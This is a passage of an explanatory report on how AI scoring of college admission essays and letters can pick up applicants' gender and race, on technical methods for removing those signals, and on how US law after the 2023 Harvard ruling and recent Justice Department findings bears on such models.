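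It isn't clear what the models were reacting to. Some participants may have stated their identity outright, and the groups may have talked about different subjects. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so the results may not apply to Black Americans. The study is relevant to admissions because a model that scores essays processes the same mixture of content, style and self-description, but it doesn't show how large the effect on an essay score would be.

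Research on dialect better isolates the effect of style. Kearney and colleagues cite Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), who gave models tweets attributed to criminal defendants. The models chose harsher sentences when the tweets were in African American Vernacular English than when they were in standard English.

Later results are mixed. Lin and colleagues (2025) found that models did worse on reasoning problems written in the dialect, but Kantharuban and colleagues (2024) found that dialect made no significant difference when models recommended universities and places to live. The dialect is probably rare in polished application essays, so these results matter more if a model also scores unedited writing or transcripts of speech.

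### AI readers in admissions offices

Some universities already use AI to score essays. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) describe a system introduced for the 2025–26 admissions cycle, after a record 57,622 first-year applications the year before. Two people used to score each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third stepped in if their scores differed by more than four points. People still make all admission decisions, but one person and one AI model now score each essay, and a second person reads it if the scores differ by more than two points.

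Fortune (2025) reports that each applicant to Virginia Tech writes four short answers and that the university spent three years developing its AI reader. Several other colleges have told Virginia Tech they are interested but are waiting to see how people react.

Virginia Tech says the AI only confirms the human score. But it also determines which human scores get a second look, so a biased AI could still affect the result. For example, if the AI scored essays by one group of applicants a point too low, it would give an 8 to an essay from that group that deserved a 9.

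| First human's score | Fair AI | Second human? | Biased AI | Second human? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, too harsh | 9 | Yes | 8 | No |
| 11, too generous | 9 | No | 8 | Yes |

If the AI is biased against a group, a reader's harsh score stands and someone rechecks a generous one, so the group's final scores would fall even though people gave all of them. If the AI is fair, the stricter threshold should catch more human errors than the old rule did, including those caused by a reader's bias. Virginia Tech says its researchers rigorously tested the model for fairness, but the FAQs don't include the results.

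The admissions office at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill has used Project Essay Grade, an automated scoring engine made by Measurement Incorporated, since 2019, according to contract documents described in The Daily Tar Heel's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025). The software scores grammar and writing style from one to four, according to EdScoop. The university says on its admissions website, as quoted by Fortune, that AI provides "data points" about the Common Application essay and the transcript, and that trained human evaluators assess every application.

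In the University of California essays, measures of style predicted household income nearly as well as topics did. Software that scores only grammar and style, and not the applicant's story, could therefore favor applicants from richer families, even if it doesn't infer anyone's identity.

Other offices use AI for different parts of the file. ABC11's *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges in the application* reports that North Carolina State University uses AI to summarize data from the application and transcript, and a person then reads the essay. Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) names the California Institute of Technology as another school that has adopted AI in admissions. Medical schools are also developing screening programs, partly because human reviewers disagree so much, according to the Association of American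 Medical Colleges.

### How common AI-written essays are

AI drafting could weaken signals of gender and race by making an applicant's style less distinctive, or add signals by giving the essay a style or self-description the applicant wouldn't have used. The effect depends first on how many applicants use AI and what they use it for.

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel ran a commercial AI detector on six years of essays from applicants to the public policy master's program. The detector flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT's release, so false alarms must be rare. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that AI had mostly written, which the program forbids. The true figure is probably higher, since the detector misses some AI text and the researchers counted only essays it flagged with high confidence.

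AI improved the essays' grammar, style and clarity much more than their substance, and international applicants' writing improved the most. Language errors are a clue to an applicant's first language and therefore to their national origin, so AI probably weakened that signal.

AI writing also created a new cue to whether an applicant is international. About 69% of international applicants submitted an AI-written essay, compared with 39% of domestic applicants. By the formula for a single yes/no cue, this difference gives an AUC of 0.65, higher than the 0.59 for identifying Latino applicants to the University of California by the presence of Spanish.

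The new cue could matter because AI writing seems to lower an applicant's chances. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each AI-written essay was associated with a probability of admission 1.5 percentage points lower, after the researchers accounted for the rest of the file. That adds up to about 3.5 points for a typical AI user, who submitted 2.3 such essays. The penalty rose to about six points when the researchers also accounted for essay quality, because AI had improved the essays and this had offset part of the penalty.

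Unmeasured differences between applicants may explain some of this, but a separate experiment supports the idea of a penalty for using AI. Admissions officers could distinguish AI-written essays from human ones with an AUC of 0.70, and they gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written. If the penalty is the same for everyone who uses AI, it affects international applicants more as a group because more of them use AI.

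A language model also gave low quality scores to the essays that officers suspected most, but its scores were not as low as the officers'. A university that replaced its readers with such a model might therefore reduce the penalty on these essays.

### Whose writing AI essays resemble

In a 2025 paper, Alvero and colleagues asked which human applicants AI-written essays resemble. They trained classifiers on human essays from the University of California to predict three facts about the writer from measures of style. They then applied the classifiers to essays that four language models had written for the same prompts.

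| | Human applicants | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Haiku | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parent finished college | 51.4% | 90.4% | 76.7% | 87.8% | 74.0% |
| Attended a private school | 14.2% | 95.0% | 90.2% | 60.8% | 83.9% |
| Grades above the median | 49.7% | 14.5% | 49.9% | 6.9% | 39.1% |

The classifiers assigned most AI essays to applicants from college-educated families and private schools. The table exaggerates the contrast, though, because the first column gives the human applicants' actual backgrounds and the others give a classifier's labels. If the school classifier mislabeled 30% of the essays from each type of school, it would label about 36% of the human essays as coming from private schools, when the actual share is 14%. That is still far below the figures for the AI essays.

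The grades are harder to explain, because three of the four models write like privileged applicants with mostly below-median grades, which seems an unlikely combination. AI essays may have a style of their own, with some features that the classifiers associate with private schools and others with lower grades. In that case the labels reflect the classifiers more than a real group of students whom the models imitate.

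*AI Admissions Essays Align with Privileged Male Writing Patterns*, a Cornell University press release republished by Neuroscience News, describes a comparison of AI-generated essays with more than 150,000 human ones. The AI-generated essays were most similar to those by men from more privileged backgrounds and varied less than the human essays. If women and men both submit essays in this style, style alone will reveal less about their gender, and a classifier trained on older essays may label many of the women as men.

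### Stating an identity in the prompt

An applicant might try to get a more personal essay by telling a language model who they are. *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by comparing essays by 30,000 applicants with essays by eight language models. Some prompts contained only the essay question, and others also stated the applicant's sex, race, location and first-generation student status.

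Adding identity information to the prompt barely changed the models' style, and it didn't make the essays resemble those of real applicants from the same group. The models tended to copy the identity words from the prompt into the essay. An applicant who mentions being Latina may therefore get an essay that says so in the same general style as everyone else's. Her essay would contain fewer implicit cues than one she wrote herself, but might include an explicit one she would have left out.

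In most of these experiments, the models invented an essay from a question or a short description. Real applicants can give a model a draft or a list of experiences. If they ask it to improve a draft's grammar, the word "softball" will remain, and so will a story about an immigrant grandmother. AI is therefore more likely to remove signals in spelling, sentence structure and vocabulary than signals in the events an essay describes. The essays that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote from the prompts alone contained no Spanish, but an applicant whose draft includes a sentence in Spanish can ask the model to keep it.

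Nobody seems to have trained a classifier on real applicants' AI-written essays to see how well it predicts gender or race. The master's program would be a good place to try, since it has essays from before and after ChatGPT's release.

### AI-written recommendation letters

Recommenders who ask a model to write a letter nearly always reveal the applicant's gender through a name or pronoun. In *"Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model"*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT and a smaller open model, Alpaca, write reference letters for women and men. The letters followed familiar stereotypes, with more about warmth for women and more about leadership for men. Social scientists had looked for the same kinds of words, which they call communal and agentic, in letters written by people. Both models are now old, and newer ones may write differently.

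AI-written letters can also indicate gender more clearly than human ones. The letters that Mao and colleagues had ChatGPT write never mixed "she" and "he", so a program could identify the applicant's gender just by checking which word appeared.

AI could weaken the signals that come from the recommender. For example, private-school letters are longer, which helps a predictive model identify them. That gap might shrink if public-school counselors with large caseloads use AI to write longer letters. But a counselor who knows a student well can still give the AI more to write about.

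## Methods for removing identity signals

AI drafting doesn't reliably make applications anonymous, so an institution that wants to keep gender and race out of a model's scores has to remove them itself. It can edit the text, edit the embedding made from the text, replace the embedding with a fixed list of criteria, or adjust the score.

| Method | What it changes | What it guarantees | Main weakness |
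|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The text | Swapping the redacted cues can't change the score | Other cues remain |
| Erasure | The embedding | With LEACE, a linear model can't detect the attribute | Other models may still detect it |
| Marginalization | The score | Swapping the cues can't change the score | Can penalize the better-qualified group |
| Rubric features | The list of inputs | Only listed criteria can affect the score | Biased labels can distort the criteria's weights |

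### Redaction

Isley and colleagues prove that any model must give the male and female versions of a file the same score if redaction makes them identical, but this guarantee covers only the cues that the redaction changes. A classifier could still detect gender in their redacted files and, weakly, in Alexander and colleagues' masked residency letters.

Software that removes identity signals can miss some of them. In *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) audited a tool that sorts CVs for academic jobs in the Netherlands. Before scoring a CV, the tool removes names, contact details, addresses, birth dates and national identity numbers. In 300 invented CVs, it removed every email address but only 87.9% of phone numbers. It also missed names with a middle initial, such as "Ada K. Lovelace". Fixing that bug raised the share of surnames it removed from 92.3% to 96.6%.

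Changing the name at the top of a CV to one typical of another gender or ethnic group moved its score by about 0.6 points out of 100, roughly as much as changing the phone number. The tool deliberately keeps the names of institutions because they help predict whether an applicant suits the job. Hiding them moved scores about twice as much as changing the applicant's name, and real institutions might affect scores more than the invented ones in the test.

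### Redacted résumés that still reveal identity

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to the cues that ordinary redaction leaves. They wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of women or men from four ethnic groups. All versions of a résumé had the same qualifications.

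The tested models identified ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, could identify ethnicity from the list of languages alone, and its macro F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.13 without that list. The languages didn't help it identify gender, but adding activities raised its F1 on that task from 0.47 to 0.77, and adding volunteering and hobbies raised it to 0.98.

Tan and colleagues then had 18 models compare each version with the same résumé without these details. On average, the win rates of the best and worst groups differed by about 6.5 percentage points. Résumés suggesting a Chinese man usually did best, and those suggesting a Malay or Indian applicant tended to do worst. Asking the models to explain their decisions didn't reliably help. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, so the study probably overstates how much a typical redacted résumé reveals.

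Language models can also add gender cues that the applicant's information didn't contain. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having five models write German résumés from 30 anonymous profiles of real job seekers, pairing each profile with 40 different names. The researchers then removed the names and personal details, neutralized gendered job titles and trained a classifier to guess the gender of the original name from word counts.

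The classifier's AUC for gender was 0.90 on résumés by GPT-4o-mini, 0.92 on those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.65 to 0.75 on those by three Qwen models. Every profile appeared with every name, so the gender differences came from the models' writing. The strongest clue was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often with women's names. GPT-4o-mini tended to use "Fachmann" with men's names. The redaction merged "Fachmann" with its female form, "Fachfrau", but left "Fachkraft" as a separate word. The classifier could barely detect whether a name was German or Turkish, with an AUC between 0.50 and 0.58.

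A university that uses AI to summarize applications should therefore redact them before the summary, not after it.

### Projecting gender out of an embedding

Erasure methods edit the embedding instead of the text. They need a sample of applicants whose gender is known, from which they learn what to remove. The simplest are projections, which remove one direction from the embedding and leave the rest unchanged.

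Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and the sample contains two women and two men:

| Applicant | Original embedding | After projection | Distance of first number from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A | (10, 4) | (8, 2) | 3 |
| Woman B | (4, 10) | (2, 8) | 3 |
| Man A | (4, 2) | (6, 4) | 1 |
| Man B | (2, 4) | (4, 6) | 1 |

The women's average is (7, 7) and the men's is (3, 3). Both numbers differ by gender, so deleting one would still leave a gap between the groups in the other. The averages differ along the diagonal, where both numbers rise together. Projection removes each applicant's position along that diagonal. This lowers both of the women's averages by 2 and raises both of the men's by 2, so both groups average (5, 5).

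Null-space projection removes gender information from the vectors that represent a text. A programmer trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, removes the direction it uses, and repeats this with new classifiers until they can no longer predict gender. Each round can also remove useful information.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to do it in one step. They proved that a linear model can't predict a group better than a constant guess exactly when all groups have the same average embedding. The reason is that a linear model's average output for a group depends only on the group's average embedding. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible:

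new embedding = x − W⁺PW(x − average)

Here x is the original embedding. W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P picks out the part correlated with gender, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. In the example above, LEACE gives the same result as the simple projection.

Belrose and colleagues used two methods to remove part-of-speech information from a language model's embeddings. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of null-space projection deleted 360 and still left some of the information.

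### What linear erasure leaves behind

After the projection in the example, a standard linear classifier would give every applicant a 50% chance of being a woman. But the women's first numbers are both 3 away from 5 and the men's are both 1 away, so a decision tree could separate them perfectly by checking whether the first number is between 3 and 7. The admission models that Lee and colleagues built from essays and letters were made of decision trees, so LEACE's guarantee wouldn't apply to them.

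Linear erasure can also leave most of the gender gap in a linear model's predictions once the model is refitted. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from the embeddings of short biographies and used them to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between how often the classifier recognized women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158.

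*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation. Suppose 30% of women and 20% of men are strong applicants, and a method makes strong women and strong men have the same average embedding, and weak women and weak men too. The difference between the overall averages for women and men is then

(0.30 − 0.20) × (average for strong applicants − average for weak applicants)

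If the share of strong applicants differs by gender, an eraser such as LEACE that makes the overall averages for men and women equal, yet keeps any linear signal of quality, must leave a gender difference among equally strong applicants. Without that difference, the overall averages could be equal only if strong and weak applicants also had the same average, and then a linear model couldn't tell them apart.

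He and colleagues confirmed this on chest X-rays. LEACE seemed to hide whether a patient had a chest tube when they tested all patients together, but a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A university that uses erasure should therefore test whether a classifier can predict gender among applicants with similar ratings, as well as in the whole pool.

### Adversarial and nonlinear erasure

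Adversarial training is meant to remove information about gender while the model learns to score. The model converts each file into an internal representation, from which one branch predicts the score and another predicts gender. Training improves the gender branch but also changes the representation to make gender harder to predict. This can remove gender information that is encoded nonlinearly, but it does not guarantee complete removal, because a new classifier may be able to predict gender from the representation even if the gender branch cannot.

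Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys compared adversarial training with redaction on synthetic résumés whose training scores penalized women. The table gives the share of the best applicants, according to the fair scores, who reached the model's top 100. The figures are averages over nine embedding models.

| Method | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 93% | 40% |
| Adversarial training | 91% | 61% |
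| Redaction | 82% | 66% |
| Both | 88% | 69% |

Redaction left a much smaller gap than adversarial training did. Combining the two methods identified more of the best applicants of each gender but didn't consistently narrow the gap.

Newer methods remove nonlinear information more thoroughly. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) found that gender became steadily harder to recover as they kept fewer dimensions of the embedding. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) trained a network to compress each embedding into a code and rebuild the original from the code plus the person's gender. Since the network receives gender separately, the code doesn't need to contain it, and a penalty discourages statistical dependence between the code and gender.

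On biographies, this method cut the accuracy of gender prediction to about 56%, close to chance, while models could still predict profession with 74% accuracy. With the best earlier method, accuracy on profession was about 61% at a similar level of erasure. The proof behind the method assumes that everything else in the text is independent of gender, which is unrealistic for applications in which women and men report different activities and careers. Simai and colleagues warn that erasure doesn't guarantee fairness.

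### Why complete erasure forces equal selection rates

If an embedding is completely independent of gender, so is any decision based on it alone. The share of women among the people selected must then equal their share of the pool:

P(woman | selected) = P(woman)

Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply for 250 places, and the 250 strongest applicants are 150 women and 100 men. A model that uses only an embedding with all gender information erased would select about 125 of each, so at least 25 of the strongest women would lose their places to weaker male applicants.

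Equal rates are an improvement if the two groups are equally qualified and past raters favored one of them, but harmful if the groups differ in qualifications. An institution whose ratings may be biased often can't tell which situation it is in, and erasure produces equal rates in both.

LEACE only makes a linear model's average scores equal for women and men, so selection rates can still differ. In the two-number example, a woman still has the highest first number after projection. However, Isley and colleagues point out that even partial erasure can bring selection rates much closer to equality.

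### Marginalization

Marginalization leaves the trained model unchanged and gives it both a male and a female version of each file. The final score is a weighted average:

final score = w × score of male version + (1 − w) × score of female version

A method that gives an applicant the same final score whether or not the gender cues in their text are swapped will show no bias in a swap test. But it treats every effect of those cues as an error, even when gender stands in for something relevant that the model can't detect.

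In the public service example from the discussion of omitted variables, a model that can detect gender but not public service experience adds 1.2 points for women and 0.8 for men. Marginalizing over gender with equal weights gives everyone 1 point, which makes women's average score 0.2 points too low and men's 0.2 points too high.

### Rubric features

The other methods try to remove gender from a detailed representation of the file. With rubric features, an institution starts from nothing and includes only the criteria it considers relevant. Isley and colleagues worked with a master's program's admissions staff to define 396 of them:

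| Part of the file | Number of features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 14 | Clarity, grammar, relevance to the prompt |
| Work history | 8 | Seniority, years in each sector |
| Letters | 39 | Strength of endorsement, technical skills mentioned |
| Academic record | 335 | Majors, honors, grades in particular courses |

OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored each application on these features, and a linear model learned a weight for each feature. The language models received the full files and could have scored women and men differently, so the researchers also had them score male and female versions of each file.

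They then repeated their experiment with artificially biased ratings. The rubric model had almost no bias in the swap test, however much the altered ratings favored men. At every level of bias, the group it selected was the most gender-balanced and had the highest original scores. The result was similar when they judged the groups by grades and by scores on the GRE, the graduate entrance exam.

Marginalization did better overall than the remaining methods, but it selected substantially fewer women than the rubric model, and the people it selected had weaker academic records. As in the public service example, this happened because marginalization removed an advantage that probably reflected missing information rather than favoritism toward women. Here, that was the 0.67-point advantage the embedding model gave to female versions of a file. Isley and colleagues didn't test orthogonalization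 because they thought its theoretical drawbacks ruled it out.

Models with the embeddings predicted the biased ratings better than the rubric model did, but the rubric model predicted the original ratings best. The officers based their scores almost entirely on things the rubric covers, so the extra information in the embeddings mostly helped the models predict the added bias. A university that chose the model that best matched its past, biased ratings would have chosen one that was worse at predicting the original ratings.

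The test favored the rubric in two ways. The officers who helped design the rubric also gave the scores that the researchers treated as correct, and the added bias depended only on gender, which the rubric leaves out.

Biased ratings can still distort a rubric's weights. Suppose the rubric in the public service example now records the experience, half the applicants are women, and raters give every man one point too many and every woman one too few. A model with only this feature will value public service at 1.6 points instead of 2. It undervalues the experience because more women have it, so men who have it also get too little credit. The same could happen with majors and courses. In the experiment, the share of women selected stayed stable even when the bias was large, so the distortion seems to have been small.

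A rubric also takes a lot of work. Isley and colleagues studied the program's guidelines, watched officers evaluate files, took part in committee discussions and manually resolved disagreements between the officers' assessments and the language models'. They argue that this work is also useful in itself because it can get staff to discuss which criteria should count.

### Whether removing identity removes context

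Some details that reveal identity also reveal merit or circumstances. An applicant may have founded a Black student union or spent years translating for immigrant parents. If a program deletes these details, a reader can't give credit for the leadership or take the family duties into account when judging a B in calculus. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that rubric features exclude information about group membership even when an institution has a good reason to consider it.

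Evidence from hiring suggests that anonymizing applications can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Leininger and colleagues cite an experiment in France by Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in which firms that had volunteered to take part became less likely to interview minority candidates when résumés were anonymous. One explanation is that recruiters could no longer make allowances for weak points in a minority candidate's record. Another is that firms already inclined to favor minority candidates may have been more likely to volunteer.

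Redaction can be selective. For example, "Founded the Black Student Union" can become "founded a student organization", which keeps the evidence of leadership but removes whom the organization served. Staff can also add relevant circumstances to the rubric, such as hours spent on family responsibilities, so that applicants of any background get credit for them. But staff have to think of each circumstance in advance, and an unusual life story may not match any item.

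An institution can also hide the details from the model but not from human readers. The Dutch tool, for instance, only suggests an order for reading the CVs, and the committee still reads all of them and makes every decision. This works less well when a university has too many files to read closely, because the model's ranking then determines who gets a full reading.

A detail that signals identity may also be relevant to a job, but that doesn't justify every use of it. Tan and colleagues note that a robotics club may suggest technical skill as well as gender. But the models ranked the groups similarly in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations, which would be surprising if the rankings reflected useful skills. In a separate test, the résumés differed only in the language listed, and all four models chose the version associated with Chinese applicants most often, even though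 none of the jobs required a particular language.

Removing identity cues takes much less useful information out of recommendation letters than out of personal essays. Changing "she" to "they" in a letter removes a strong gender cue and almost nothing a reader needs. In an essay about growing up as the daughter of undocumented parents, the identity cues are part of the story, and thorough redaction would leave little of it.

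## What US law says about race revealed in an essay

In Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard, the 2023 case that ended race-conscious admissions, the Supreme Court allowed universities to consider what applicants write about race for some purposes but not others. A human reader can try to follow that distinction, but a model trained on past decisions may have no way to do so.

### What the Supreme Court allowed and prohibited

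The case combined lawsuits against Harvard and the University of North Carolina (UNC). Harvard's readers could consider race when giving an applicant an overall rating, and UNC's could give a substantial "plus" for it, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023). The Court ruled against both programs. The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause binds public universities, and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies the same standard on race to private universities that take federal money, which nearly all do.

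Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in the majority opinion that universities could still consider "an applicant's discussion of how race affected his or her life", Inside Higher Ed reported. But he added that they may not "establish through application essays or other means the regime we hold unlawful today". The Harvard Crimson quoted his requirement that any credit for such a discussion be "concretely tied to a quality of character or unique ability".

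Roberts wrote, for example, that if a university rewards an applicant for overcoming racial discrimination, the reward must be for that person's courage and determination. If it rewards an applicant whose heritage inspired them to lead or to reach a goal, the reward must be for what that person could contribute. The ruling permits but doesn't require universities to consider such experiences, so a university may also redact race from essays.

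### Applying the ruling to a human reader

Suppose a Black applicant writes that security guards used to follow her around a shopping center, and that she persuaded the owners to retrain them. A reader may give her credit for persistence but may not add a point for her race. A white applicant who fought another injustice just as persistently should get the same credit, and a Black applicant who mentions race only in passing should get none for mentioning it.

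Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Inside Higher Ed in 2024 that this is "a fairly clear line". Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented, thought the exception for essays was a false promise, because the rest of the opinion left universities so little room to consider race.

Even if the law clearly distinguishes rewarding applicants for their race from rewarding them for qualities they show in writing about it, outsiders can't easily tell which a reader did, since either would raise the same essay's score. Robert Massa, an enrollment consultant, told Inside Higher Ed that colleges should train their readers, use a consistent point system and record how each essay affected the decision.

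### Why a model can't easily follow the same line

Suppose that before 2023 a university's readers gave one point for founding a student club and two points for being Black. The university then trains a model on their scores without a race column. If few of the other applicants are Black, the model will learn to add about three points for "founded the Black student union" and about one for "founded the robotics club".

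Only one of the three points is for leadership. An auditor who compared the two phrases would notice the gap, but couldn't tell from the model alone whether the extra two points are for race or for something lawful, such as more demanding work by the founders of Black student unions. To find out, the auditor would need to know applicants' races and compare, for example, the past scores of Black and white founders of robotics clubs.

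A swap test is also less useful for mentions of race than for pronouns. Changing "Black" to "white" in the essay about the security guards would change the experience it describes, so a difference in score might be lawful.

Rubric features come closer to what Roberts described, because an institution can ask for a score on persistence or leadership without asking for one on race. But a language model that applies the rubric to the full essay might still give different scores to equally persistent applicants of different races. Telling it to ignore race may not be enough, since such instructions made the small model Gemma 2B more biased in Nguyen and Tan's simulated admission decisions.

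### The dispute over proxies

Lawyers disagree about when a university may use a criterion that correlates with race. Edward Blum, the president of Students for Fair Admissions, said on the day of the ruling that the law wouldn't allow "direct proxies for racial classifications". That leaves unclear what counts as a direct proxy, because nearly everything in an application correlates with race to some extent.

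The federal government's position depends on the institution's intent. The Department of Justice's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025) defines an unlawful proxy as a neutral criterion that an institution chooses because it correlates with a protected attribute, or uses to help or hurt a group. One example is an essay about "obstacles", if the institution uses it to favor people who discuss experiences "intrinsically tied to protected characteristics". The guidance also warns against preferring low-income or first-generation students in order to admit more members of a racial group, but it recommends financial hardship as a criterion when the institution has no demographic goal. These recommendations aren't binding.

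Under this test, the same model could be lawful at one university and unlawful at another, depending on why each chose it. For example, a university might choose between two essay-scoring models that predict college grades equally well. In the department's view, it would be using an unlawful proxy if it chose one because that model ranks more Black applicants near the top, but not if it chose the same model because it was cheaper.

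Starr thinks universities may credit any experience that bears on an applicant's potential, but may not use essays just to find out applicants' races and then reward membership in a group. She examined 65 highly ranked colleges and found that 43 had prompts about diversity, identity or adversity in the first admissions cycle after the ruling, up from 35 a year earlier. The number that required applicants to write about their identity rose from 11 to 17. Starr found hardly any prompts that seemed designed only to reveal race.

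Two cases about public high schools support a narrower ban on proxies than the government's. A selective school in Virginia replaced its entrance test with a system that considered grades, essays and family income and reserved places for students from every middle school. Evaluators didn't know applicants' race. The share of offers going to Asian American students fell from about 73% to 54%, but a federal appeals court upheld the system in 2023. Another appeals court upheld Boston's use of grades and ZIP codes to fill places at its selective schools. The Supreme Court declined to hear either case in 2024, which left both rulings in place without endorsing them for the rest of the country.

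### The findings against Duke's law school

In 2026 the Department of Justice began applying its view of proxies to individual universities. Its August 6 letter, *United States' April 18, 2025 Title VI Inquiry Findings* (2026), accuses Duke University's law school of discriminating in favor of Black and Hispanic applicants to its 2023, 2024 and 2025 classes.

Part of the evidence is how Duke reads applications. Under its policy, reviewers don't see data on applicants' race, but the school told them to tag short answers with labels such as "Diversity/Services" and to consider background, such as being a first-generation student, when judging weaker academic records. The department concluded that these background factors worked as proxies for race. It also cited Duke's policy that reviewers may consider how race affected an applicant's life, although this policy closely follows Roberts's own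 words.

The internal emails are stronger evidence of intent. Administrators described a preference for applicants committed to the rule of law as "possibly helping our diversity goals", and the dean promised to "work even harder" to enroll a racially diverse class. Some of this could describe lawful recruitment, but the reason for adopting an admission criterion matters a great deal under an intent test.

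The department also compared scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test:

| Median LSAT score | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted Black applicants | 164 | 166 |
| Admitted Hispanic applicants | 170 | 171 |
| Admitted white applicants | 172 | 173 |
| Admitted Asian applicants | 173 | 173 |
| Rejected white applicants | 167 | 168 |
| Rejected Asian applicants | 168 | 169 |

These medians don't prove much by themselves. If a school ignores race but considers more than test scores, the median scores of its admitted students will usually differ by race when its applicants' scores do. Comparing applicants with similar credentials is more informative. According to the department, a Black applicant in 2025 was about 3.5 times as likely to be admitted as an Asian applicant with similar credentials.

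The statistical models behind this comparison accounted for test scores, grades and race, but apparently not for essays or recommendation letters. Part of the gap could therefore come from lawful credit for what applicants wrote, although that credit would have to be large and very unevenly distributed to explain the whole gap.

Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, said it was illegal to use "'diversity' essay questions to identify preferred races for admission", according to Fortune's *DOJ accuses Duke law school of favoring Black applicants* (2026). Duke replied that it was reviewing the department's letter and would obey the law in a way that fits its academic mission. The department is seeking a voluntary agreement.

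The Duke case creates a problem for universities that want to audit a model. The 2025 guidance recommends that institutions rigorously check whether their neutral criteria are proxies for race, which is hard without data on race. But the department used an admissions dean's report on the number of Black, Latino and Asian students in a class as evidence of Duke's intent. A university that tests whether its model can infer race from essays would be wise to record why it is testing and to keep the results from the people choosing applicants.

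### Other universities and the courts

The Department of Justice made a more direct accusation about essays in *Justice Department Finds UCLA Law School Discriminates Based on Race in Admissions*, published on October 1, 2026. It said that UCLA's law school had designed its prompts to draw out information about race, and that staff had told prospective applicants how to reveal their race in their answers. If true, this is much closer to what Roberts prohibited than asking an open-ended question about an applicant's background.

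The department has also accused the medical schools of Yale, UCLA and the University of California, Davis. UCLA's medical school said its admissions were "based on merit" (Fortune, 2026). Yale drew criticism for negotiating with the department (ABC News' *Yale faces backlash for talks with the Justice Department regarding its admissions*, 2026). UNC's Chapel Hill campus, which uses software to score essays, has settled, agreeing not to use race in admission decisions, and will keep its federal funding (Law360's *UNC Settles Fed Probe Over Admissions, Antisemitism*).

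The department's findings are accusations, not court rulings. On November 2, 2026, federal judge Myong Joun dismissed its lawsuit seeking records of individual applicants to Harvard because the government hadn't taken the required steps to seek voluntary compliance before suing (Chiasson and Spenner, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Admissions Lawsuit Against Harvard*). He didn't decide whether Harvard was following the 2023 ruling, and the government may sue again. The Department of Justice has also joined a private lawsuit against UCLA's medical school, which could test the use of personal statements more directly.

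As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided how a university may score an essay about race, or whether a text model that infers race from essays breaks the law.

### Disparate treatment by a model without a race column

A university commits disparate treatment if it treats applicants differently because of a protected attribute, for example by using a model that adds points for an entry in a race column. Deleting the column doesn't rule out disparate treatment, because the university could instead choose essay features that reveal race and reward those.

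A model trained on race-conscious decisions from before 2023 is a harder case because it may reproduce some of the old preference through essays even if nobody intended that. Under the Constitution, a plaintiff has to show that an institution acted at least partly because of a policy's effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. A university that didn't know about the effect would have a good defense, but that defense would be much weaker if an audit revealed the effect and the university kept the model to preserve that effect.

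### Disparate impact

Disparate impact means that a neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification, whatever the institution intended. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits it in employment. An applicant must first show that a particular practice, such as using a model to evaluate résumés, causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if that defense succeeds, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally good alternative with less disparate impact.

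Disparate-impact claims are much weaker against universities. Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination. Federal agencies extended it to disparate impact through regulations, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue to enforce those regulations. The Justice Department repealed its own in December 2025, after President Trump told agencies to make such cases a low priority. Employees and job applicants can still sue over disparate impact under Title VII.

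The models Lee and colleagues trained on 2019–20 applications show how this test differs from a comparison with past admissions. When the university sorted applicants by test score, about 34% of underrepresented minority (URM) applicants reached the top pool, compared with 61% of the others. An employer would have to justify a disparity that large. The model without sensitive attributes selected URM applicants at the same rate as everyone else. It therefore had no disparate impact on them in this sense, even though it selected far fewer of them than the model that included race.

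### Why forcing equal selection rates may be unlawful

Forcing a model to select applicants of different races at equal rates can itself be disparate treatment. Suppose a model selects 20 of 100 Black applicants (20%) and 280 of 900 others (31%). To select 30% of each group, a university could lower the cut-off for Black applicants and raise it for everyone else. Ten more Black applicants would get in, and ten other applicants would lose their places because of their race.

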